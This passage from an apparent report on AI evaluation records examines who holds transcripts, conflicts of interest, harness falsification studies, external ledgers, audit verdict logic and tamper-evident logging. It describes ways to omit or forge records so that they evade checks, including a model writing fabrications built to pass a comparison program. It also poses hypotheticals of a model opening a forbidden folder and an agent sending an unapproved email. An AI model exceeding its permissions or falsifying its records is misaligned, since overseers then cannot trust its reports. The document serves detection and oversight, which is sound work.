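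Some ties, such as the developer's power to delete records, call for a yes-or-no rule. The developer either can or cannot delete a transcript on its own, even if it is hard to find out which. Custody does not become partly independent because fewer of the developer's engineers have that power. Financial and personal ties vary by degree. A customer that provides 2% of an archive's income has less influence than one that provides 60%, and no particular percentage in between marks the start of dependence.

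A sensible rule would therefore prohibit the developer from having any power over the record and limit its ties to the custodian. The limits would be somewhat arbitrary, and some developer would stay just under them, for example by owning 19% of an archive when the limit is 20%. Small ties can also add up. An archive might earn a fifth of its income from a developer, employ one of the developer's former managers and depend on a contract with the developer that comes up for renewal every year. Each tie could fall below its limit, but together they might still make the archive very reluctant to annoy the developer.

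The inspection standard has mixed the two approaches. Under the 2012 edition, an inspection body had to be independent "to the extent required" by the conditions of its work and meet the minimum requirements for its class, according to *LF-56-Inspection* (2016), a checklist from the accreditation body PJLA. The 2026 edition requires every inspection body to be impartial and divides only independence into two types, according to CITA's *New ISO 17020 Standard Introduced* (2026). An in-house inspector may thus lack independence but still has to be impartial, much like the in-house archivist whom Duranti would accept as a trusted custodian.

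### Whether disclosure cures an overlap

Disclosure is a reasonable remedy for some financial interests. A reader who knows that an archive earns a fifth of its income from the developer can be more sceptical of what the archive says about the developer. But a reader who learns that the developer's engineers can delete transcripts has no sensible way to adjust for it, because someone looking at 394 files can't tell whether there were originally 400.

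NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) treats disclosure of an audit's scope and method as critical to the audit's credibility, especially when the auditor weighs many factors instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. The agency also considers independence crucial to public trust and does not suggest that disclosure can replace it. BSA, a software industry group, warned the agency that requiring companies to publish internal assessments could make them examine themselves less thoroughly. This is a serious objection to publishing findings but a much weaker one to publishing a list of overlaps, because disclosing who owns the archive, who pays it and who can delete its files does not reveal what the tests found.

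Disclosure can help even when it doesn't fix the problem. A regulator that learns of a deletion clause can refuse to rely on the archive, and a developer that has to publish the clause may decide not to ask for it. Both benefits require disclosure before anyone acts on the record.

### An internal audit team with its own storage

Suppose a developer's internal audit team keeps the 400 transcripts on a server that no engineer can access. According to Gomez and colleagues, internal auditors report directly to the board and should have unrestricted access to internal information. The team may be able to protect the records by stopping a product manager from removing the six transcripts before a launch.

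Whether the custody is independent depends on who is relying on it. For a board that wants to know whether the engineers followed the rules, the engineers are the evaluated party, and the audit team may be independent enough of them for the board's purpose. For a regulator, the evaluated party is the whole company, including the board, so the audit team's custody is not independent because the board can order the team to delete the files. Auditors may also be less independent of management than the organisation chart suggests, and Gomez and colleagues cite concerns about preserving independence in fast-moving companies run by their founders.

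An internal audit function can be an in-house team, an internal head of audit working with outside specialists, or fully outsourced. Keeping some or all of the work in-house reduces the exposure of sensitive information but raises more doubts about independence. Outside specialists make custody of the records more independent only if they hold a copy that the board cannot take back.

### An outside custodian in the developer's cloud account

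Suppose a university archive holds the transcripts. It shares no owners, staff or business with the developer, and its contract forbids deletion. But to save money, it stores the transcripts in a section of the developer's cloud account, so the developer can shut the archive out or delete its files.

If only the archive has the key, encryption stops the developer from reading transcript 217 or forging a convincing replacement, but the developer can still delete the encrypted file. If the archive keeps an index elsewhere, it will notice the loss but won't be able to recover the file. Custody is therefore not independent, because the developer controls whether the archive's copy survives. The contractual ban on deletion doesn't change this, since it only gives the archive a claim for compensation if the file is deleted.

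The Commission's reasoning about cloud storage applies here. A broker may have full remote access to its records, but the provider owns or operates the machines and can block that access. In this example, both the cloud company and the developer can block the archive's access. If the archive opened its own account, the developer could no longer do so. A second copy with another provider would also protect it against the cloud company, and might cost little for 400 text files.

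### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI built to test AI models. In January 2025, Epoch stated that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set that Epoch was preparing to withhold. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the material. He also wrote that Epoch's contract had stopped it from disclosing the partnership until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with the mathematicians who contributed problems.

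The problems and solutions are part of the evaluation record, because nobody can check a score without them. Owning them lets OpenAI see most of the answers in advance, which could make a high score meaningless even though ownership does not let OpenAI alter the transcripts that Epoch holds. This is a reason for caution about the scores, but it is not evidence that OpenAI misused the answers. Ownership may also give OpenAI a say over who else can see the problems. The problems have to stay secret to be useful, but the evaluated company should not decide who gets access.

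The hidden set is a check against advance access to the answers. If a model does much better on problems OpenAI has seen than on equally hard hidden ones, readers have reason for suspicion. But a small set can reveal only a large gap. If a model solves a quarter of 50 hidden problems, the standard error of that score is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 50), or about six percentage points, so a ten-point advantage on the familiar problems could easily be due to chance. Testing also makes the hidden questions less secret, because a model running on OpenAI's servers has to receive each question there.

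Withholding solutions from OpenAI does not change the payment or the contract. Epoch can be an independent custodian of the hidden answers if OpenAI cannot demand them, but it still has a reason to want further commissions. The disclosure in January 2025 let readers take this into account, but it came too late for contributors who might have declined to take part. If several developers paid into a fund that Epoch controlled, and Epoch owned the problems, no developer would need to see any of the answers.

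## Why it matters who wrote the record

An archive with no ties to the developer can still hold a false or incomplete record, because it keeps what it receives. If the evaluator sends it only 394 of 400 transcripts, the archive will be missing six, however neutral and secure it is. A later reader can check whether the record was accurate and complete when the archive received it only if someone else recorded the same events.

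### Integrity and completeness

A custodian can use a hash to show that a file has not been altered, but not that it is complete, because the hash depends only on what is in the file. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, lists completeness as a non-goal. The system protects the events that reach it but does not guarantee that all events do.

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) borrows a further distinction from ISA 315, an international auditing standard that separates completeness from occurrence. Occurrence means that the recorded events really happened. A sealed archive of 394 genuine transcripts has integrity and satisfies occurrence, but it is incomplete. If someone had added six invented transcripts before sealing it, a reader would count 400 files and find every hash correct, but the archive would fail on occurrence as well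 as completeness.

A log can be accurate and unaltered and still lack the information a reader needs. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a log can support a legal finding only if it shows what category the events belong to and how they relate to each other. Transcript 217 shows the model opening a second folder, but this is a violation only if an instruction in force at that moment put the folder off limits. Janssen gives the example of two AI agents in one company, one allowed to read confidential documents about a deal and the other allowed to send messages to the trading desk. Every action is permitted, so a plain list of actions cannot show whether confidential information passed from one agent to the other. Janssen has designed an experiment to test the argument on panels of experts but has not yet reported results. If he is right, people must decide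 which questions a log will be used to answer before they can judge whether it is complete.

### Sixteen frameworks with one writer each

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether someone who was absent from an agent's run can check the record written by the harness, the software that runs the agent. They first audited sixteen open-source frameworks for coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Thirteen had no append-only log, and the other three had logs that the framework itself wrote. One of those three also computed a checksum, a kind of fingerprint, over its own log.

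Claude Sonnet 5 did the auditing and had to quote a file and line of source code for every verdict. A second model, from another company, agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and gave partial credit on the last. Two people re-judged a sample of verdicts on the audit's other properties and agreed with Claude on 26 of 33, slightly below the researchers' 80% minimum. For the property behind the headline result, human reviewers re-judged only aider, the one framework on which the two models disagreed, and confirmed that it had no such record. The headline result therefore rests mainly on models' reading of the code. The sixteen frameworks also exclude closed-source products and UK AISI's Inspect, which would probably do no better with its default settings.

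The researchers then tested whether a harness's own seal would expose a false record. They gave aider, a coding assistant, a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before, and made it falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a statement that the agent had re-run all the tests and that every one had passed. The hash chain worked as designed and verified in all 28 runs, because aider falsified the record before hashing it.

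Records can also be wrong when no one has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If a model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It does the same when a call contains an argument it does not accept. In 28 unmodified runs with GPT-5.5, 19 of the saved records lacked tool calls, and 37 of the 412 calls the model sent were missing. Across 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader. Nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent.

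This matters to an evaluator who wants to know what a model tries to do. Suppose that in test 217 the model had made three simultaneous calls, one of them to open the forbidden folder. SWE-agent would have rejected all three, so the folder would have stayed closed, but the transcript would not show the attempt. Nobody would have meant to hide it, and even a perfectly independent archivist would have kept the incomplete transcript in good faith.

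### What readers notice

Researchers tested whether a careful reader could spot a false record from its contents alone. They took 115 records and made an altered copy of each by removing one item, changing one, or adding one that never happened. They refined their method until Claude Sonnet 5, looking at both copies side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. Three models and a panel of twenty people then judged the copies one at a time. Three people judged each copy, and the majority decided.

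| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations but also raised the most false alarms. The difference between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate is about 44 percentage points, the same as Claude's. If someone had altered six of the 400 transcripts with similar care, then at these rates Claude would flag about three of the six along with 20 clean transcripts, and Gemini would flag about five along with 164 clean ones. The human readers were unpaid volunteers whom the researchers knew, and professional investigators might do better.

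Omissions were especially hard to detect. The researchers asked two of the models whether the records from the aider experiment were faithful. Claude doubted 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but it also doubted 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek doubted more of the faithful records (11 of 14) than the incomplete ones (8 of 14). The invented statement about passing tests was easier to catch because it described a test run whose output appeared nowhere in the record. Claude flagged it all 14 times and DeepSeek 11 times.

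With a record, the three model readers correctly named the software fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less from the final code alone. But they misjudged the strength of their evidence. Gemini put the share of its cited passages that rested on something other than the agent's own words at 96%, when the true share was 41%. For Claude, the estimate was 87% and the true share was 69%. An evaluator therefore cannot safely rely on a model reader to identify which parts of a transcript deserve trust.

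### A ledger outside the harness

A second writer is a party or system outside the evaluated party's control that records the same events separately. A harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so Dai and colleagues built a second writer that recorded both. Their ledger, which the harness could not write to, logged every request to the model and every reply, as well as the processes that started and the files that changed.

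A program then compared the two accounts, treating anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the harness's record as a fabrication or a rewrite. The program needed a short set of rules for each record format, including exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself.

The strongest test used 84 runs of three harnesses with GPT-5.5, and the researchers fixed all their rules before the first run. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. It did report missing items in 15 of the clean records, but these were tool calls that SWE-agent had in fact dropped. To check that the rules were not too lax, the researchers also compared 199 clean records from this test and an earlier one with ledgers from the wrong runs, and the comparison flagged all 199.

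The earlier test covered five record formats and used runs for which nobody had written rules. The program caught 109 of 115 alterations, but its false-alarm rate is less convincing. With only the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, it flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals. After they added more exemptions, it flagged one. It had flagged most of the 37 because a harness records the last tool output of a run but never sends it back to the model, so that output does not appear in the ledger's log of model traffic. The added exemptions are reasonable, but the researchers wrote some of them after reading the records used in the test.

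They also gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger and asked it to write fabrications that would pass. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded, because the program checked only whether the ledger contained the sentence. A one-line fix, written after the first of two rounds, caught all 50 attempts in the second. But the stricter rule also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness, where the original had flagged none.

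A harness could also give the same false result to both the model and the record. In 14 further runs, the researchers altered the harness to report a failed software test as passed before either the model or the record received the result. The ledger's log of model traffic then contained the false result too, so a second writer that watches only the conversation can accurately record something false. The log of processes exposed the false result because the operating system had recorded that the test program ended with a failure code. It did so in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, with no false alarms in 14 control runs.

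The study covered only fourteen coding tasks of at most seven minutes each, and an evaluation that lasts for days may produce many more harmless differences between the two accounts. For a run's final command, the ledger captures only the failure code, so changes to the text of the output can go undetected. The ledger can also show that the model made a statement, but not whether the statement is true. Its storage needs were modest. It took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, and the researchers calculated that 1.08 times would be enough. Confidentiality may be a bigger problem, because whoever keeps such a ledger can read everything that passes through it.

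The ledger's operator could still rewrite it. The researchers therefore retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 test, and each matched the ledger exactly. When they later added two more harnesses, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls, so this check may not always be available.

In an AI evaluation, the provider is usually the developer of the model being tested. If an outside evaluator runs the harness, the evaluator's log and the developer's server log are separate accounts of the same conversation, and neither side can quietly change both. This works well when the two have opposing interests, but badly when both want the six transcripts to disappear. If the developer runs the tests on its own servers, it controls the harness, the ledger and the provider's copy, so three matching files would count as only one account.

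### Three verdicts on a claim

According to Zhao, a claim about an AI agent is auditable only if four things are settled before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period that the claim covers, the records and who wrote them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" is too vague to audit, but a claim such as "In all 400 tests, the model opened only the folders that its instructions permitted" could be auditable.

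An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish a single violation. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every relevant action and each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record. Transcript 217, if authentic, contradicts the claim about the 400 tests even if the other 399 transcripts are missing. Clean transcripts, however many there are, support the claim only if the reader also knows that no others exist.

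Zhao's proof of this uses two possible histories. In the first, the evaluator ran 394 tests, and the model obeyed its instructions in all of them. In the second, the evaluator ran 400 tests, the model disobeyed in six, and nobody recorded those six. The archive is identical in both histories, so any method that reads only the archive must give the same verdict on the claim that the model obeyed in every test. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

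Signatures and hash chains cannot show that an evaluator left six of 400 transcripts out of the log, because they would be identical if those six had never existed. Checkpoints, which are hashes of the log held by an outside party, have the same limit. A checkpoint taken when the log held all 400 transcripts would expose a later deletion, but no checkpoint can reveal transcripts that were never logged.

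The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents any, and that independent writers are accurate. Dai and colleagues' aider experiment shows that a harness can also invent things, but this doesn't help the claim, because it only adds more histories that would leave the same archive. The assumption that nothing is invented matters more when a transcript is used to contradict the claim, since a forged one could wrongly implicate a model. The reader therefore has to authenticate transcript 217 before relying on it.

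Zhao illustrates the verdicts with an invented firm whose AI agent sends emails. The firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and attachment before the agent sends any external email with an attachment. The agent's signed log passes verification and lists three such emails, but the firm's mail gateway, which every external email has to pass through, recorded four. Without the gateway's separate record, nobody would have known to look for the fourth. However, that record shows only that somebody used the agent's account. A person may have sent the email, so the auditor cannot yet say that the agent broke the policy.

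Zhao invented the case as a teaching example and has not tested the method on real audits. The core argument is a matter of logic, so it does not depend on such a test. But a trial could show how often auditors would have a second record good enough to reach a verdict other than "undecidable".

### Sampling against a second list

Suppose that a second writer has a complete list of the 400 tests and the archive holds 394 transcripts. An auditor draws *n* entries at random from the list and asks the custodian for the matching transcripts. The auditor misses the omission only if all *n* entries happen to be among the 394. The chance of finding at least one missing transcript is therefore

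1 − C(394, *n*) / C(400, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Checking 50 entries finds at least one omission about 55% of the time, and checking 150 finds one about 94% of the time. A single gap would then justify checking the whole list.

Sampling is much less likely to catch a rarer omission. If only one transcript were missing, checking 50 entries would find it 12.5% of the time, and checking 150 would find it 37.5% of the time. With file names on both sides, a computer could compare all 400 entries and find every gap. Sampling is useful when each comparison takes human effort, such as when an auditor has to read the transcripts under supervision.

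The calculation works only if the auditor draws from the second writer's list. An auditor who samples from the archive's own index will never find a missing transcript, even by checking all 394. In financial auditing, the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, warns that confirming the debts a company has recorded cannot be relied on to reveal debts it left out. Australia's auditing standards board, the AUASB, requires auditors to give every item in the population a chance of selection, but an omitted transcript has no chance if the developer supplies the list.

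Sampling in the opposite direction, by checking archived transcripts against the second list, finds transcripts of tests that never took place. But a list of test numbers will not expose an invented transcript filed under a genuine number. To catch this, the second writer would also need to hold the contents of each transcript, or at least a hash that it computed from its own copy.

### When no second writer exists

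Without a second writer, an archive can still provide evidence against the developer, but it cannot support a claim that every test was clean. The developer could make a narrower claim, that none of the 394 transcripts in the archive shows a violation. A reader can check that claim, but it reveals little about how the model behaved across all the tests. Zhao recommends that auditors report such cases as undecidable, name the record that would have settled the question, and list any lost log as a separate finding.

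Other sources can help a reader detect missing records. If a test plan lists 40 challenges with ten attempts each, the reader can expect 400 transcripts. But if six are missing, the developer can say those attempts crashed, and the plan can't show otherwise because it predates the tests. Numbering events as they occur gives better evidence. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes a design for multi-agent systems in which recorders outside the agents number every event on each channel they watch, so a missing event leaves a gap in the sequence. This method can't detect missing events on channels that no recorder watches.

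An entire evaluation can also go unreported. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, includes a question about whether anyone tested earlier versions of the model without reporting the results. If a developer tests a model privately five times and invites an outside evaluator for the sixth test, the evaluator's record may be complete and accurate for that test but contain nothing about the first five.

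Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when records are incomplete. Treating a missing entry as proof of good behaviour would reward omission, but treating it as a violation would punish honest mistakes, and SWE-agent's missing calls show that ordinary software makes them. It seems fairer to keep the verdict undecidable and stop the developer from advertising a clean result, since the developer wants to make the claim and could have let somebody else record the tests. Zhao suggests that official guidance ask each organisation to name a second writer for every class of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely. To limit the intrusion, the second record would contain only the fields needed for the decision, and there would be limits on who may read it and how long it is kept.

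## How changes can be detected without trusting the custodian

If all 400 transcripts reach the custodian complete and accurate, an outsider can use several technical methods to check whether anyone has changed them since. These methods make records tamper-evident, meaning that changes leave a trace, but not tamper-proof. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to stop people from altering or destroying digital records in their own custody, and aim only to make such tampering detectable.

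### Write-once storage

Write-once media, such as recordable compact discs and paper printouts, accept new data but prevent changes to existing data. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), point out that cryptography cannot prevent someone from deleting a log entry, so prevention requires hardware of this kind. They mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder could not erase the log.

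If the evaluator's harness had printed each transcript as it ran, nobody could have removed the six transcripts remotely. But whoever holds the paper can destroy it, and whoever holds a write-once disc can copy the other 394 transcripts onto a new one and throw the old one away. Nothing on the new disc would show that it was a replacement. Some commercial products are weaker still, because they use ordinary hard disks and enforce the write-once rule in software, which an insider with full privileges and physical access can bypass.

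### Hash chains

Each link in a hash chain depends on its own entry and every entry before it. If *xᵢ* is the *i*-th transcript and *H* is the hash function, the *i*-th link is *hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁*, *xᵢ*). In a chain of 400 transcripts, changing one character of transcript 217 changes link 217 and all 183 links after it. Comparing only lengths can miss almost every change. In the web readings that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, 298 pages had a different hash on the second reading, but 294 of them were exactly the same length.

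The chain detects changes made by someone who can alter the transcripts but not the links. A custodian who holds both can alter transcript 217 and quickly recompute the 184 links, and the new chain will verify. Cutting off the end is even easier. If the six were the last six tests, deleting them would leave a valid chain of 394.

Schneier and Kelsey address both problems with a secret key that keeps changing. The logging machine shares its first key with a trusted machine elsewhere. After each entry, it uses the current key to compute an authentication code for the latest link, replaces the key with its hash, and erases the old key. Since nobody can run a hash function backwards, an intruder who arrives after entry 300 cannot recover the key needed to forge the code for entry 217. The trusted machine still has the first key, so it can compute all the later ones and check every code. When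 the log is finished, the logging machine writes a closing entry and destroys the last key, so nobody can shorten the log and close it again at an earlier point.

This method assumes that the logging machine is uncompromised at first, and it protects only entries written before an attacker takes control. A developer that keeps the log on its own machine controls it from the first entry and can save a copy of the first key.

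### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued digital certificates, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. In the summer of 2011, an intruder took over all eight servers that managed its certificates, according to *Black Tulip* (2012), the report by Fox-IT, the security company that investigated. The logging software ran on the same servers, and the intruder had full administrative rights.

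DigiNotar's software signed blocks of log entries so that staff could check later whether anyone had changed them. All but two of the log files passed this check, and both failures came from one server. On a different server, someone, presumably the intruder, switched logging off from 2:13 to 10:12 on the morning of 2 July. The files on either side of the gap still passed because the entries they contained had not been changed.

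Fox-IT identified 531 rogue DigiNotar certificates. An attacker used one to intercept traffic meant for Google from roughly 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran. The investigators could not establish how many rogue certificates existed, because the intruder had deleted database records and 236 serial numbers had no obvious link to any log entry or recovered certificate. They concluded that suspicious log entries supported only inconclusive observations and that their absence proved nothing. Users could no longer rely on certificates from the affected servers, and DigiNotar was bankrupt within a month of the public disclosure.

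Records held elsewhere exposed the DigiNotar breach. On 19 July, the company repaired a routine test that compared issued certificates with the back office's administrative records, and the test found a mismatch. In late August, a user's Chrome browser, which made extra checks of Google's certificates, rejected a rogue Google certificate that DigiNotar had failed to revoke. If an AI developer stores its evaluation logs on servers that its engineers administer, an investigator who suspects those engineers will face the same problem as Fox-IT.

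### A hash held by an external witness

A custodian can no longer rebuild a chain unnoticed once an outsider holds its last link. After the 400th test, the evaluator could send link 400 to a regulator, a university or a newspaper. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, the link is 32 bytes long, and in practice nobody can reconstruct the transcripts from it. If someone later changes or removes a transcript, the recomputed link will not match the deposited one. The firm in Zhao's invented email case had a signed, hash-chained log, but no outside party held a link from it. One of the recommended next steps was to deposit a link with an outside party.

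The witness might also be dishonest, for instance by agreeing to backdate a deposit. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) considers how to trust a timestamp when the timestamping service might collude with its customer. It starts with a "digital safety-deposit box", a service that keeps a dated copy of every document. This exposes private documents, requires a lot of storage, and fails if the service loses its copy. Customers can avoid all three problems by sending a hash instead and getting back a signed, dated receipt, but the service can still lie about the date.

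One of their two solutions links the receipts of different customers. Each receipt includes the hash from the previous customer's request, and the service tells each customer who came next. To backdate a doctored transcript to March, the service would have to insert it between receipts that other customers already hold. A sceptic can ask the next customer for their receipt, then the customer after that, for as long as they like. The service could then cheat only by preparing a chain of fake receipts longer than the most suspicious sceptic would check.

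The other solution needs no central service. A public procedure uses the document's hash to choose, effectively at random, *k* other users who have to sign and date it. If a fraction *ε* of users would help a forger, the forger has to try about *ε*⁻ᵏ hashes on average before all the chosen users are accomplices. If half the users are corrupt and *k* is 40, this takes about a trillion attempts. Each attempt may take little computation for someone forging a transcript, because adding a single space changes the hash, so *k* has to be fairly large.

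A deposited hash shows when it was deposited, which may be well after the test. Haber and Stornetta acknowledge that after such a delay, the timestamp is evidence only that nobody has backdated the document. An evaluator who finishes on Monday and deposits the hash on Friday has four days to rewrite everything. Hourly deposits would shorten this period and make missed deposits noticeable. At DigiNotar, several missed deposits in a row could have drawn attention to the eight-hour gap.

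An evaluator can also show that a record is no older than its stated date. Stornetta and his co-authors (1992) say this requires the record to include events that nobody could have predicted. For example, the evaluator could put that morning's lottery numbers in the first entry of the log.

A hash can prove that a transcript has changed, but recovering the original text requires that someone has kept a copy.

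### Merkle trees

To check transcript 217 against link 400 of the hash chain, a reader needs the 183 transcripts that came after it, or their hashes. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. The custodian hashes each transcript, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. The root depends on every transcript, and the witness needs to hold only the root.

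To prove that transcript 217 is in the log, the custodian supplies the transcript and an *inclusion proof*, the neighbouring hashes on the path up to the root. The reader hashes the transcript, combines the result with the first neighbour, hashes again, and repeats this with each remaining neighbour. If the final result equals the deposited root, the log contains that exact transcript. Each level doubles the number of transcripts covered, up to 2⁹ = 512 for nine levels, so a log of 400 needs at most nine hashes, or 288 bytes at 32 bytes each.

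For a log this small, the saving hardly matters, since a list of all 400 hashes would be only 12.8 kilobytes. It matters more if the log has a separate entry for every step an agent takes. With a million entries, the list would be 32 megabytes, but a proof would need only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach tested their version on a log of 80 million events. It produced a 3-kilobyte proof, whereas a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes. It could also record 1,750 events per second on a single processor core.

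Crosby and Wallach also wanted readers to be able to compare two versions of a log. Suppose the witness holds one root from after the 200th test and another from after the 400th. A *consistency proof* shows that the later log begins with the same 200 transcripts as the earlier one. In a common tree layout, the proof takes seven hashes, or 224 bytes. Three cover the first 128 transcripts, the next 64 and the next 8, and together reproduce the old root. The other four cover the next 8, 16, 32 and 144 transcripts, and all seven together reproduce the new root. If someone has altered any of the first 200 transcripts, no set of hashes can reproduce both roots.

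Evaluators may sometimes have to delete material, such as instructions for making a weapon. Crosby and Wallach describe a way to label entries in the tree so that a custodian can delete those of an agreed kind and prove that it deleted no others. The proof doesn't show that the labels are correct, so someone who wrongly labelled transcript 217 as hazardous could delete it under the rules.

### Different logs for different readers

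A dishonest custodian can keep two logs. It could show the regulator a tree of all 400 transcripts and journalists a tree of only 394. Each tree would have its own signed root, and every inclusion proof would work against the root the reader received. Neither the regulator nor the journalists could find anything wrong on their own.

If they compare roots, they can ask the custodian to prove that the larger log continues the smaller one. If the six missing transcripts are scattered through the evaluation, no such proof exists, and the two signed roots are evidence of misconduct that the custodian cannot disown. But if the six came last, the smaller log is a genuine earlier version of the larger one, and the custodian can claim that the journalists had an old root. A closing entry stating the total number of tests would remove this excuse, because the two logs would differ at entry 395.

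Crosby and Wallach's method requires no trust in the logger, but it relies on auditors and the people who add entries to do their part. Whoever adds an entry has to pass the new signed root to the auditors immediately. The auditors have to exchange the roots they receive, at least one of them has to check each root, and at least one has to be incorruptible. Alternatively, the logger can publish its roots where all the auditors see the same ones.

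Certificate Transparency applies these ideas to website certificates. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, specified it in RFC 6962 and revised it in RFC 9162. According to *Auditable logs?* (Nordberg, 2014), it uses the kind of Merkle tree that Crosby and Wallach described. Website owners can search the public logs for certificates they never requested. Some browsers also reject certificates without evidence of logging, so a fraudster gains little by keeping one out of the logs. Regulators and customers could create a similar incentive by ignoring any AI evaluation that did not appear in a public log before it began. A developer could still run a private test first to see how its model would do.

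The IETF's SCITT drafts describe a more general service that adds signed statements about products to an append-only log and returns receipts that anyone can check. An evaluator could register the root of its transcripts there. Another IETF draft, on permissions for AI agents, requires tamper-evident audit records. But Zhao points out that the minimum required fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient of an email. A log that meets this minimum could therefore prove that nobody had altered the entry "opened a folder" without showing which folder the agent opened.

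### Attested execution

Chains, witnesses and trees protect a record only after somebody has written it. Attested execution also identifies the software that wrote it. Many processors can set aside a protected area, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, which encrypts its memory and blocks access even by the machine's operator. The hardware contains a signing key that is supposed to be impossible to extract. When software starts in the enclave, the hardware hashes it and uses the key to sign a statement of which code is running.

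*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to run safety benchmarks. The developer and the evaluator first check the enclave's signed statement. The developer then sends in its model and the evaluator sends in its test code and questions, all encrypted so that neither can read the other's material. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score, with a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. Customers can later use the model in another enclave, which loads a model only if its hash matches that of the audited one.

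Attested execution closes a gap in the history of transcript 217, where the developer's servers determined which model answered. It prevents a developer from having a cautious version tested and then passing off a different one as the audited model, and it prevents an evaluator from making up a score.

The researchers built a prototype with Amazon's Nitro enclaves. It ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small model they compressed to fit in the available memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared it with the same compressed model running on an ordinary processor and an uncompressed version running on a graphics processor.

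| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on general-knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Graphics processor | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The paper lists the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but this ratio matches the ordinary processor without an enclave. At the paper's prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. If the 400 transcripts averaged 10,000 tokens each, generating them on one enclave would cost $232 and take 25 days, compared with about $5 and five and a half hours on the graphics processor. Few evaluators would mind the extra cost, but the delay could matter before a release. Running several enclaves at once would shorten it.

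Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with built-in enclaves could reduce the extra cost to about five times, but they have not built this version. They also note that these enclaves could not yet span several graphics processors, which the largest models would require. Their system is a research prototype, but attestation already has commercial uses. The researchers compare their design to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests from Apple devices and lets outsiders inspect its software.

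In the prototype's design, the test code returns only a single overall result and the enclave has no permanent storage, so the six transcripts would disappear when the enclave shut down. To keep them, an evaluator could have the code compute a Merkle root of all 400 transcripts, include that root in the signed statement, and send the encrypted transcripts to a custodian.

Tests of agents are also difficult because the agent may use tools outside the enclave. The signed statement can show which harness requested a web page, but not that the page it received was genuine. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat the prototype as covering a single evaluation run and propose extending attestation to the tool calls of deployed agents.

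### What still has to be trusted

Anyone who relies on an enclave has to trust the company that made it, because that company's key signs the statements. In the prototype, the company is Amazon, which also develops AI models. If Amazon had one of its own models tested this way, it would be vouching for the machine that produced the evidence. Enclaves also have security flaws. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that use malicious interrupts or cause the processor to misidentify where data sits in memory.

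The researchers suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that readers can choose which statement to believe. However, every additional enclave holds the confidential model and questions, and a single broken one could leak both. Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust a hardware maker, because they show mathematically that a computation ran correctly without revealing its inputs, but the researchers say they are orders of magnitude slower.

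A witness can lose the hash, deny having received it, or help the custodian replace it. In *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, Haber and Stornetta say that their scheme depends on "the reliable availability of certain hash values" as well as on the hash functions. Using several independent witnesses reduces this risk, and each has to store only 32 bytes per deposit. Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that logging machines record one another's latest links, so that a forger would have to alter several logs at once. Competing evaluators could do this for each other.

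None of these methods can correct what the software originally recorded. If someone ran SWE-agent in an enclave, the hardware would correctly certify that SWE-agent had run, but the transcript would still lack the tool calls that SWE-agent drops. The signed statement would at least identify the exact version of the code, so a reader who suspected a missing call would know which code to check for the bug.

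## Whether a separate evaluator guarantees sound records

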